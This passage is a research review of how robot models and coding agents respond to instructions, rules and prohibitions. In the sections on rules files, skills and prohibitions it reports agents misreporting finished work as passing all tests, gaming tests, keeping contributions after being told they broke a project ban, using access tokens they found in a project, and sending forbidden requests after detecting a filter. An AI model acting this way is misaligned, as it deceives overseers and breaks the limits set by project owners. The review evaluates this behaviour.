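Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its main tests are four suites of ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the arm puts a named item in a basket, and the arrangement of items identifies the task. In the Spatial suite, it picks up one of two black bowls, and the instruction describes where the correct one is. The Long suite has longer tasks. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. *Paraphrase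 Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard tests use the same ten instructions per suite as the training data, character for character.

### Blank, meaningless and wrong instructions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in the basket with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot arm made almost the same movement as before. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached to where the bottle normally stood and grasped at the air. These are individual demonstrations, but they suggest that the model had memorised a movement for the scene.

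In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted the instruction and found that OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well on the Object suite without it. They concluded that the model had, in practice, come to ignore language.

The result depends on the suite, so that conclusion is too broad. The table shows success rates for OpenVLA-OFT and for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates for correct and blank instructions. Li and Tan's team measured the rates for wrong instructions by giving each model the instruction for a different task and checking whether it still completed the original one. The two teams' rates with correct instructions were within three percentage points of each other.

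| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Correct | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Wrong | 74.4 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 87.0 |
| π0.5 | Correct | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Blank | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0.5 | Wrong | 72.4 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the instruction effect is 0.2 points on the Object suite and about 88 points on the Goal suite, a difference that an average over the four suites would hide. The two studies that blanked the instruction also got different results on the Long suite, where Fei and colleagues found a substantial drop and Fang and colleagues found a fairly small one.

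A blank instruction is unlike anything in the training data, so it may disturb a model as well as remove information. A wrong instruction avoids this problem because the model has seen it before. But if the model fails at the original task, it may have done the task the wrong instruction describes or nothing useful. Under a wrong instruction, the original OpenVLA completed the original task in at most 2.4% of runs in every suite. This shows that the instruction affected the model's behavior, but not that the model followed it.

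*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models on the Goal suite completed the newly requested task or the original one. The models completed the new task in 76% to 99% of runs and never completed the original. When the training data includes several tasks for one scene, these models can use the instruction to choose between them.

### A new instruction in a familiar scene

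A request is harder to follow when it is possible in a familiar scene but the model has rarely or never practised it there. In one of Fei and colleagues' tests, the robot was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. Across such tests, the success rate fell almost to zero.

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to measure this. It has 50 tasks in LIBERO scenes, such as picking up an object that was previously part of the background. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task. They also recorded both measures for the familiar task from training. The table gives averages in percent. A run can count in both "touched" columns.

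| Model | Touched requested object | Touched familiar object | Completed requested task | Completed familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

When told to do something else, OpenVLA-OFT still carried out the old task about four times out of five, so the failures are mostly not random.

Lack of skill is only part of the explanation, because the models could do some of these tasks without the familiar object in the scene. When the researchers removed that object from one group of scenes, the average rate of touching the requested object rose from 39% to 64%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the right object only 32% of the time, so it had other difficulties too.

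Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the instruction's influence while the robot was running. Their method predicts one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the movement with the instruction, a₀ is the movement without it, and ω is greater than 1. The method calculates the instruction's effect on each movement and amplifies it. With ω = 1.5 and a₀ supplied by a separate model trained without language, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. The method can only amplify an existing response, and OpenVLA-OFT, which barely responded to the instruction, reached only 2.1%.

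### Why rewording can still break a robot

If robots ignored their instructions, rewording those instructions should not lower their success. Fei and colleagues found that rewording caused the second-smallest average drop of the seven changes they tested. But Li and colleagues report that success fell by 22 to 52 points across seven models on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of 4,092 reworded instructions. In a more recent comparison, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on LIBERO-Para ranged from 51% to 82%.

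The choice of suite explains much of the disagreement. LIBERO-Para uses the Goal suite, where a model has to read the instruction. Li and colleagues tested three models on all four suites with their own paraphrases. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had clearly detectable losses only on the Goal suite, of 10.4 and 7.2 points. The original OpenVLA, which depended on the instruction in every suite, lost between 16 and 38 points. A model that ignores the instruction will easily pass a paraphrase test, so robustness to rewording is a good sign only if a wrong instruction changes what the robot does.

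The type of rewording also affects performance. OpenVLA-OFT scored about 33 points lower on the Goal suite with LIBERO-Para's instructions, a drop three times as large as with Li and colleagues' paraphrases, which kept the object names.

Training on varied wording can improve a model's success with reworded instructions without making it ignore the instruction. Li and colleagues trained the original OpenVLA further on the Spatial suite, using the same movements but 210 phrasings instead of ten. Its success with reworded instructions rose from 48% to 84%, compared with 51% after the same amount of training on the original sentences. When given a wrong instruction, the model trained on varied wording completed the original task in only 2.8% of runs.

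Sensitivity to text doesn't prove that a model follows instructions either. Ide and colleagues added two neutral words, a kind of placebo, to the Object suite's instructions. The success rate of SmolVLA-LP, a small model, fell by 76 points, and two random words lowered it nearly as much. Most other models' success rates hardly changed. Yet SmolVLA-LP switched tasks correctly when the instruction required it.

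The same sensitivity distorted results on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. Its software had left text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" at the end of 85% of its instructions, so its tests of camera angles and lighting partly measured the effect of this stray text. Deleting the text raised SmolVLA-LP's success on the Object variants from 7% to 59%.

### Telling a robot how to do the task

All of these instructions say what the robot should do. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied instructions about how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". A person might give this kind of advice after watching a robot fail.

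The researchers tested five models on four tasks with a simulated WidowX arm. Three were general models, and the other two, InstructVLA and LangForce, were designed to follow instructions better. After each failure, the researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a correction of one or two sentences based on the video. One correction was to move the gripper further right, to line up with the spoon's handle before closing. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the cause of the failure.

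They then reran each failed attempt from the same starting position under three main conditions:

- a retry with the original instruction and a new random seed
- the original seed, with the correction added
- the original seed, with an inverted correction that reversed the advice, such as left for right

In an appendix, they also reran the failures with an added neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the instruction and succeed, again using the original seed. The table shows the percentage of failures that became successes in each rerun. The pooled figures weight each model by its number of failures.

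| Model | Failures | Retry | Neutral sentence | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 36.1 | 31.6 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1 | 35.7 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| General models, pooled | 390 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

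Corrections recovered 12.8% of failures, while simply trying again recovered more than twice as many. Inverted corrections did almost as well as the originals, and McNemar tests found no significant difference between the two for any of the five models. Without the retry condition, the 12.8% recovery rate could have looked like modest evidence that the corrections worked.

The comparison with the retry is flawed, though, because the correction kept the seed that had just produced a failure, while the retry got a new one. The seed controls the random noise in the model's movements, so the new seed gave the retry another chance to succeed that had nothing to do with the instruction.

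Park and colleagues therefore repeated the corrections with the retry's seed. Across the 684 failures of all five models, the retry recovered 20.9%. Corrections recovered 10.2% with the old seed and 10.8% with the retry's seed, so the seed explains almost none of the gap between corrections and the retry. Inverted corrections recovered 8.2% with the old seed and 10.5% with the retry's seed, only 0.3 points below non-inverted corrections with that same seed.

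The neutral sentence also shows that a longer instruction wasn't the problem. It recovered 19.7% of the same failures with the old seed, about twice as many as the corrections did. The advice itself seems to have hurt these models, perhaps because they had rarely seen such sentences in training.

Advice during the task didn't help either. In another test, a second AI model monitored the robot and could add advice every eight steps. When it gave advice only after detecting a problem, the general models' average success rate hardly changed, from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it gave an instruction every eight steps, the rate fell to 56.5%. Some of this advice may have been wrong, so the test is weaker evidence than the reruns.

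### Training with an instruction for each movement

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. In a typical recording, the robot reaches, grasps, lifts and releases while the instruction stays the same. A model can learn from such recordings which task an instruction refers to, but it gets little practice at changing its movements in response to a change in the instruction. The wording also varies little between recordings. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

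To test this idea, the researchers divided 43,771 recordings into segments and had a language model describe the movement in each one. For a recording of a robot moving a spoon, the first description might be an instruction to lower the gripper over the spoon and close around it. The researchers trained the five models on these descriptions along with the original instructions. They trained the control models the same way, but with only the original instructions.

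They then compared the robot's path under a correction with its path under the opposite correction. If the first correction said "left" and the second said "right", the first path should lie further left. This applies the reversed-instruction test to the robot's movement, so it works whether or not the robot completes the task. If the robot ignored the corrections, its paths would differ in the expected direction about half the time.

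| Outcome | Controls | Trained on segments |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that differ in the instructed direction, % | 52.7 | 84.4 |
| Median difference in that direction, cm | 0.15 | 1.74 |
| Task success without advice, % | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Failures recovered by a retry, % | 13.1 | 14.4 |
| Failures recovered by a correction, % | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| Failures recovered by an inverted correction, % | 3.8 | 9.6 |
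| Failures recovered by a neutral sentence, % | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| Change in success with advice at every check, points | −13.1 | −2.0 |

Segment training made the models respond to directions. The 84% figure somewhat overstates how often they followed them, because some agreement occurs by chance. A robot that followed the advice in 69% of cases and moved at random in the rest would score about 84%. The measure covers only left, right, up and down, so it can't show whether the robot followed advice about timing or about which part of an object to grasp.

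Responding better to directions didn't consistently raise task success. After segment training, corrections still recovered slightly fewer failures than retries, and about as many as the neutral sentence. Corrections recovered more than retries only for InternVLA-M1 (21.0% versus 16.5%), and chance could explain that difference (p = 0.31). The clearest practical gain was that constant advice did much less harm.

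A robot can move left as told and still miss the spoon because it moved too far, closed the gripper too early or had a second problem that the correction didn't mention. It can also succeed on a retry without any advice. Testers therefore need to report both whether the robot responded to the instruction and whether it completed the task. Fang and colleagues did this by counting contact with the requested object separately from completed tasks.

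The training experiment doesn't show which feature of the new sentences mattered, because the sentences changed during the task and also described movements. The retraining was limited too, so fuller training might give different results. Without advice, the public versions of the five models had succeeded about 67% of the time, much more often than either retrained group.

### Tasks where the advice matters

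The original tasks can't show much about advice, because a robot can often complete them without it. Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, three tasks in which the image doesn't show how the robot should act:

- **Path:** an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction says which side is open.
- **Grasp:** the instruction says whether to hold the carrot by its green or orange end.
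- **Place:** the instruction says whether to put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel.

A scripted robot could complete all three tasks. Each model attempted each task 24 times, 12 with each version of the instruction. A carrot on the plate counted as a completed task even if the robot had grasped the wrong end. Whether the robot had followed the advice was scored separately, among completed attempts only. The last column below shows the share of all attempts in which the robot completed the task and followed the advice.

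| Task | Models | Completed the task, % | Followed the advice, % of completed attempts | Did both, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Public | 14.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Path | Controls | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Path | Trained on segments | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grasp | Public | 55.0 | 54.5 | 30.0 |
| Grasp | Controls | 50.0 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Grasp | Trained on segments | 42.5 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Place | Public | 50.8 | 52.5 | 26.7 |
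| Place | Controls | 23.3 | 46.4 | 10.8 |
| Place | Trained on segments | 37.5 | 44.4 | 16.7 |

In the Path task, every successful robot reached over the barrier instead of going around it. In the other two tasks, a robot that ignored the advice would match it by chance in about half of its completed attempts, and no group followed the advice clearly more often than that.

On Place, segment training raised completion from 23% to 38%, but the share of completed attempts that followed the advice stayed near 50%. The models had probably just become better at putting the spoon on the towel. Someone looking only at task success could mistake this for better instruction following.

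Because the analysis looks only at completed attempts, a robot that reached for the green end as told and then dropped the carrot wouldn't count as following the advice. This would make the models look less responsive than they were if the requested grasp was harder for the robot than its usual one. Recording which end the robot touched first in every attempt would avoid the problem.

The training sentences may explain why the models' response to directions didn't carry over to instructions about parts of objects. About 84% of the sentences mentioned a direction of movement, such as "left" or "down", but only 0.24% mentioned the near or far part of an object, and 0.004% identified a part by its colour, as in "the green end". Park and colleagues haven't yet tested whether adding more sentences about parts would help.

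## Do project rules and prohibitions change what software agents do?

A project's instruction file can change how an agent works without improving the result. If the file says to install packages with a program called uv, a tester can measure whether the file makes the agent use uv more often and whether it helps the agent fix more bugs. Most experiments that compare agents with and without an instruction file measure only bug fixes, because existing coding benchmarks already score them.

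### Rules that contradict the existing code

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to extend a small web application with a feature that reports a task's details. The feature could return the task's ID as a number or as text, and the tests accepted either. The researchers set up six choices like this one. With no relevant code to copy, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. The prompt included an instruction to follow existing conventions, and when all the existing code used the opposite option, the agents copied it in 359 of 360 runs.

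An agent's default behaviour therefore depends on the project as well as the model. To test whether guidance could override that default, the researchers asked the agent to use the option that none of the existing code used. A run counted as a success if the agent used that option and its code passed the tests.

| Guidance in the task description | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
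| A written rule | 59 of 60 |

In four open-source projects, adding a written rule to the agents' automatically loaded file raised success from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120. As with McMillan's marker comment, the baseline was zero, so nearly all of the compliance was an effect of the rule. The rule's wording may have helped, because it included a statement that the rule took precedence over existing code, which few rules in real projects include.

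### Do instruction files improve the work?

The best-known test of whole instruction files is *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, from ETH Zurich (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task once with no file, once with a file its own software had generated, and once with the developers' file. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the agent's code passed all the tests.

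| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by about two points on the same benchmark and by half a point on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an older benchmark of software bugs. Neither drop was statistically significant. The effect on cost was clearer, with generated files making runs 20% to 23% more expensive and developers' files adding about 19%.

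The agents didn't ignore the files. They used uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. That comparison is partly between different projects, and projects whose files mention uv probably have other signs that they use it, so the effect of the mention itself may be smaller.

An experiment that removed one part of the file at a time gives better evidence. When the researchers deleted the testing instructions from generated files, GPT-5.2's average cost fell from 47 to 37 cents per task on the new benchmark and from 33 to 28 cents on SWE-bench. Its success rate didn't change detectably on either, so the instructions apparently made the agent do more work without helping it solve more tasks.

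Much of the information in the generated files was probably available elsewhere in the project. After the researchers deleted the other documentation, generated files improved performance by 2.7% on average. Many rules also have purposes that these tests don't measure, so a rule about naming or package management can work perfectly without changing the success rate.

A smaller experiment also found a change in behaviour but not in success. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, repeating each task three times per condition. Claude's success rate was 55.6% with the project's file in the prompt and 53.3% without it. Codex's was 56.9% with the file and 58.8% without it. The experiment could have missed even a large effect on success, since Khatri estimates that the design would detect a true 30-point difference only 57%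 of the time.

One of the files warned that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this pattern afterwards, in only four or five tasks, so it still needs to be tested.

Following a rule can also lower an agent's score. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents small programming projects with a one-page rules file, a neutral file of the same length, or neither. Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests with neither file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

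The rules file told agents to add idempotency keys, which are labels that let a server recognise a repeated request. It also told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for these keys. Only Codex added them. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

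The rule changed Codex's behaviour a great deal, and the new behaviour failed the hidden tests because Dhuri had decided that the other rule should take priority. Each project ran only once per condition, and the 11 steps came from four projects, so we can't tell how often Codex would make the same choice again.

### Why tests of skills disagree

Two large experiments on skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts, produced very different results. In *SkillsBench*, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 publicly available programming skills in 3,920 pairs of runs. On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without the skill and 76.9% with it.

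The choice of tasks explains some of the gap. The *SkillsBench* reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions, so its average partly reflects how much skills help on tasks where they are known to make a difference. Subject matters too, with a gain of 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, which models already know well.

Han and colleagues also made conditions favourable for the skills by writing ten programming tasks from the contents of each one and loading it explicitly at the start of the run, so agents couldn't miss it. Even so, 92 of the 98 skills had no statistically significant effect, while four helped and two did harm. At the 5% level, up to about five of 98 useless skills would appear to have an effect by chance, so some of these six effects may not be real.

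The most convincing success was a skill for a configuration library called Viper, which raised the share of checks passed from 59.6% to 77.3% and helped in all four combinations of agent and model. Agents were supposed to use the library in these tasks, but in half of the runs without the skill they never added it. At the other extreme, a skill for a Python programming technique lowered the score by 17 points. Transcripts of harmful skills show agents copying the skill's templates even where these contradicted the task, for example by putting required files in the wrong place, so an instruction can change what an agent does and still make it less likely to follow the user's request.

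Skills that agents write for themselves before starting a task have mostly failed to improve results. In *SkillsBench*, they lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model), but their accuracy rarely improved. How often agents load an instruction is therefore a poor measure of its benefit.

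*Learning by Doing* (2026) had more success with skills that software compiled from verified records of earlier runs. On one benchmark, they raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at low reasoning effort from 50.3% to 72.8%. The study also compared skills with letting a model reason for longer. Skills helped all three models more than maximum effort did on a second benchmark, but on a third, two of the three gained more from extra effort. A company choosing between skills and longer reasoning needs this comparison as well as the one between models with and without skills.

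### Compliance in real commits

*Do They Do as They Are Told?*, published in November 2026, examined 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 public projects, together with the instruction file in force at the time. Unlike in experiments, researchers did not choose the agents' tasks. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a script to check each one. Of these instructions, 2,053 had an accepted script and at least one commit to check.

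Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every applicable commit, never followed 37.3%, and followed only the remaining 8.3% some of the time. This split is partly due to limited data, since about a quarter of the instructions had only one applicable commit and could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86% still scored 0% or 100%.

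Faulty scripts could also push scores to the extremes. When one of the researchers checked 94 of the scripts by hand, only 71.3% correctly tested the instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which could make agents appear never to follow an instruction that they do follow. 62% of the scripts reported compliance when given a commit with nothing relevant in it. The study filtered out commits that touched no file of the right type, but some irrelevant ones probably remained and counted as compliant.

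The larger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody knows what the agents would have done without each instruction. If a file requires a certain style of function name and all the existing functions already use it, an agent would probably copy that style anyway, judging by Zhu and colleagues' results. Huang and colleagues would label such a rule as matching default behaviour. The scripts also read whole files rather than just the changed lines, so an agent could get credit for code someone else wrote.

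Where the scripts are right, the 37.3% of instructions that agents never followed are easier to interpret, because they can't have raised compliance in the commits studied.

Commits also don't show whether agents followed rules about how to work, such as running a code checker before finishing. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) checked agents' actions as well as their code and found that agents violated 43.1% of the applicable project policies. Nearly half of the violations happened during the work, so a study of commits might not find them.

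### What before-and-after data could add

Because instruction files have version histories, researchers could compare commits from before and after a developer added a rule. Plenty of earlier commits should be available, since *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) found that 58.3% of the rule files in its sample appeared after the period of agent work it studied.

Suppose agents follow a naming convention in 60% of commits in the month before a project adds a rule requiring it, and in 85% the month after. In similar projects that never added the rule, compliance rises from 60% to 75% over the same two months, perhaps because a better model came out. Subtracting that 15-point rise from the project's 25-point rise leaves an estimated effect of 10 points.

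The estimate assumes that compliance would have risen equally in both groups without the rule, which is doubtful. Developers often write a rule just after an agent has broken the convention several times. If that was an unlucky streak, compliance would have recovered anyway. Developers may also correct the old code on the same day, which gives the agent better examples to copy. Researchers could avoid both problems by restoring the project to an earlier state and running the same tasks with and without the rule.

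### Instructions that ask for unusual behaviour

*MultiVerse*, also from November 2026, avoids some coincidental compliance by using instructions that require agents to depart from their usual behaviour. It simulates 35 services, such as email and messaging, and scores whether agents follow the instructions separately from whether they complete the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to email her husband about moving a family dinner. A standing instruction requires the agent to text him a reminder to check his inbox after such an email. If the agent sends a correct email but no text, it completes the task but breaks the instruction.

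Attempts like this made up 30.6% of the failures, not of all attempts, in the two settings with such instructions. If half of all attempts had failed, attempts like this would make up about 15% of the total.

Annotators designed the instructions to make a strong reference model fail, and kept a task only if the model failed it. Failures are therefore more common in these tasks than in ordinary use, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents break users' instructions in general.

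*MultiVerse* doesn't measure the effect of the instructions either. It has tasks with and without behavioural instructions, but they are different tasks, and the researchers warn against treating the difference in results as the effect of adding an instruction. Rerunning the tasks that have instructions with those instructions deleted, and applying the same instruction checks, would provide the missing baseline.

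### Prohibitions

Prohibitions matter most for safety, and the number of violations that remain is as important as the size of the reduction. Suppose an agent alters a faulty test to make its code pass in 40% of tempting tasks, and a rule against this lowers the figure to 4%. The rule has a large effect, preventing 90% of the violations, but the agent would still cheat about 40 times in 1,000 such tasks.

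Yang and colleagues studied a prohibition that had almost no effect: some open-source projects ban contributions written by AI. They asked four agents to fix problems in such projects and counted how often an agent declined because of the ban. As with the disclosure rules, they compared a baseline with runs that quoted the ban in the file agents load automatically. They also tried a general reminder to obey the project's AI policy. Separately, they sent agents that had broken the ban one message that named it and asked them to correct their submission.

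| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| General reminder | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Ban quoted | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Message after the violation | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Quoting the ban raised refusals from none in 118 runs to three in 116, an increase of less than three percentage points. When projects' rules required a person to carry out a critical step, agents in the baseline handed over that step in none of 37 runs.

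Models can follow some prohibitions. In the *RealControlBench* experiment, small models had little trouble leaving out commas when told to. A ban on AI contributions contradicts what the user has just asked for, because following it means not doing the job at all, whereas a ban on commas only changes how the model does the job. The position of the text can't be the whole explanation, because quoting the project's disclosure rule in the same file had raised Claude's compliance with that rule by 40 points.

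The agents also submitted nothing to the real projects, and preparing a fix for a person to review might seem harmless. That justification is weaker after a message that names the ban and asks the agent to withdraw, yet GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases. A useful next test would state in the rule that it takes precedence over the user's request, as Zhu and colleagues' rule did for existing code.

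Dhuri's experiment also included acts closer to a security breach. Three agents were given tasks where the easy way to finish was forbidden, such as using a web address marked "do not use" or running a destructive administrative command. A filter between the agent and the simulated service blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in three of 45 runs without the rules file and in two of 45 with it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly a 12-point reduction to a 7-point increase, so the experiment can't show whether the file helped.

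One result does suggest that the rules file restrained an agent. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode, an agent running a DeepSeek model, used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, it tried to use a token it had found in only one of five runs, and the filter blocked the attempt. Dhuri plans to test this result again because it was one of many secondary measures.

The filter stopped all 11 forbidden requests in these 90 runs. In another 45 runs with the neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in seven. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the other two conditions always had the filter for these tasks, so there is no comparable figure for the rules file without it. If an act must never happen, blocking it in software is safer than relying on written rules, however well they work, provided the block covers every route to the act.

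### Can a prohibition suggest the forbidden act?

An agent that reads a rule against editing the tests also learns that it could edit them. Similarly, an agent could hardly have called the address marked "do not use" in Dhuri's projects without first reading about it. A prohibition could therefore prevent some violations and prompt others, and comparing behavior with and without it would show only the net effect.

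To separate the effect of mentioning an option from the effect of forbidding it, a tester could add a condition that mentions the option without forbidding it, such as "the test files are in a folder you can edit". Suppose agents cheat in 10% of runs with no sentence, 25% with the neutral mention and 12% with the ban. Mentioning the option then raised cheating by 15 points, and forbidding it removed 13 of them. Comparing only the runs with the ban and the runs with no sentence would make the ban look almost useless. Locking the folder without mentioning it would work better here than writing a rule.

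A prohibition may also make a model suspect a test. Few ordinary requests include "do not cheat", and a model might behave better because it expects someone to check. The effect could then be smaller in real use than in the test, because the same rule would be one of dozens and nothing else would suggest an evaluation. Testers can reduce this risk by placing the rule in a realistic project file and keeping the other rules the same in every condition. They can also count how often the model mentions being tested in each condition, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

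Signs of supervision don't always prevent violations. In one of Dhuri's runs without the rules file, OpenCode listed the programs running on its machine, which revealed that a filter was active. It then sent a forbidden request anyway.

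## Why would a model register an instruction and not act on it?

In the runs where Claude Code acknowledged McMillan's `// @tracked` rule, it left the marker off 28% of its functions. It had read the rule and could write the marker, since it marked the rest. The table lists five possible explanations for this kind of failure, with an observation that would favour each.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
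|---|---|
| The model can't do what the instruction asks | It still fails when the instruction is the whole task, such as spelling a given word backwards |
| A strong default wins | Its failures match what it does without the instruction, and it fails less often when the default isn't available |
| Too many rules compete | It follows the rule on its own but misses it in a long list |
| Reasoning draws attention away from the rule | The same model follows the rule with reasoning switched off |
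| Later computation doesn't use the instruction | The model's internal activity reflects the instruction, and strengthening that activity changes the output |

Several of these causes can contribute to the same failure. For example, a strong default and a lack of skill both seem to have contributed to the failures of Fang and colleagues' robots.

### How many rules can a model hold?

Adding rules to a prompt often makes the task itself harder. A request for five paragraphs makes a 50-word limit difficult to meet, so a model that exceeds the limit may still have registered it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this problem by using rules that don't affect each other. Under each rule, the model must replace one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone", throughout a meaningless sequence of nouns. Each rule applies to a different word, and a program checks every replacement.

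A model would rarely write "stone" instead of "lake" without being told to, so the instruction causes almost all of the correct replacements.

Kutomanov gave 2,958 of these tasks to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The tasks had between one and 256 rules and texts of up to 10,240 words. Kutomanov estimated from the 642,430 individual replacements that the model can handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right. The estimate falls to 18 or 19 if every word in the text needs replacing. In all nine attempts with 256 rules, the output completely lost the structure of the text.

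With everything else equal, doubling the number of rules reduced the odds of a correct replacement by about 35%. A model that was right 95% of the time would drop to about 92.5%. A rule's position in the list also mattered. The first eight rules did about equally well, but the odds for rules 65 to 128 were roughly 60% lower than for the first.

The number of rules alone is a poor measure of load. Given eight rules, the model got about half of the replacements right in a text made from only eight different words, but nearly all of them right in a longer text with 64 different words. A long project file may therefore burden an agent less than a short list of rules that apply to every line. This might partly explain why McMillan found no effect of file length.

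These numbers come from one old model and one prompt template, and newer models can probably hold many more rules. The task also doesn't show whether the model forgot a rule or remembered it and failed to apply it. Asking the model afterwards which word should replace "lake" would help distinguish the two.

With ordinary instructions, the apparent size of the decline depends on the measure. Kutomanov's review describes a test by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time. With ten instructions, it followed each one 85% of the time on average, but followed all ten in only 21% of responses. If it had still followed each instruction 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would have followed all ten only 54% of the time, which accounts for more than half of the drop from 94% to 21%.

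### Does reasoning make models miss constraints?

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li and colleagues found that 13 of 14 models scored lower on IFEval when asked to reason step by step. Llama-3-8B had the most striking drop, at 16 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4.

They read the individual responses and found that reasoning had also helped in some cases. Models that reasoned were better at producing valid JSON (a structured data format) and at meeting odd requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. In most of the failures, the model forgot a limit or added something meant to be helpful, such as English text in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

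Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraint. For each new token, the model combines information from earlier tokens, and its attention weights determine how much each one contributes. The weights on the constraint's words were lower when the model had reasoned before answering.

This is weak evidence for their explanation. Attention weights add up to one, so any text between the prompt and the answer is likely to reduce the share left for the constraint. A control that inserts irrelevant text of the same length would show whether the reasoning itself matters.

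Many newer models have a built-in reasoning mode that researchers can switch on and off without changing the request. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this on IFEval with two families of open models. Planning constraints require the model to count or coordinate parts of the whole response, while precision constraints require an exact form that one stray character can break.

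| Effect of switching reasoning on | Qwen3, five models | Hunyuan, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prompts with every constraint met, points | −3.5 to −0.6 | 0 to +3.3 |
| Prompts that switched between pass and fail, % | 10 to 20 | 19 to 24 |
| Change on planning constraints, points | +5.3 (all models pooled) | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Change on precision constraints, points | −8.5 (all models pooled) | −9.6 to −5.3 |

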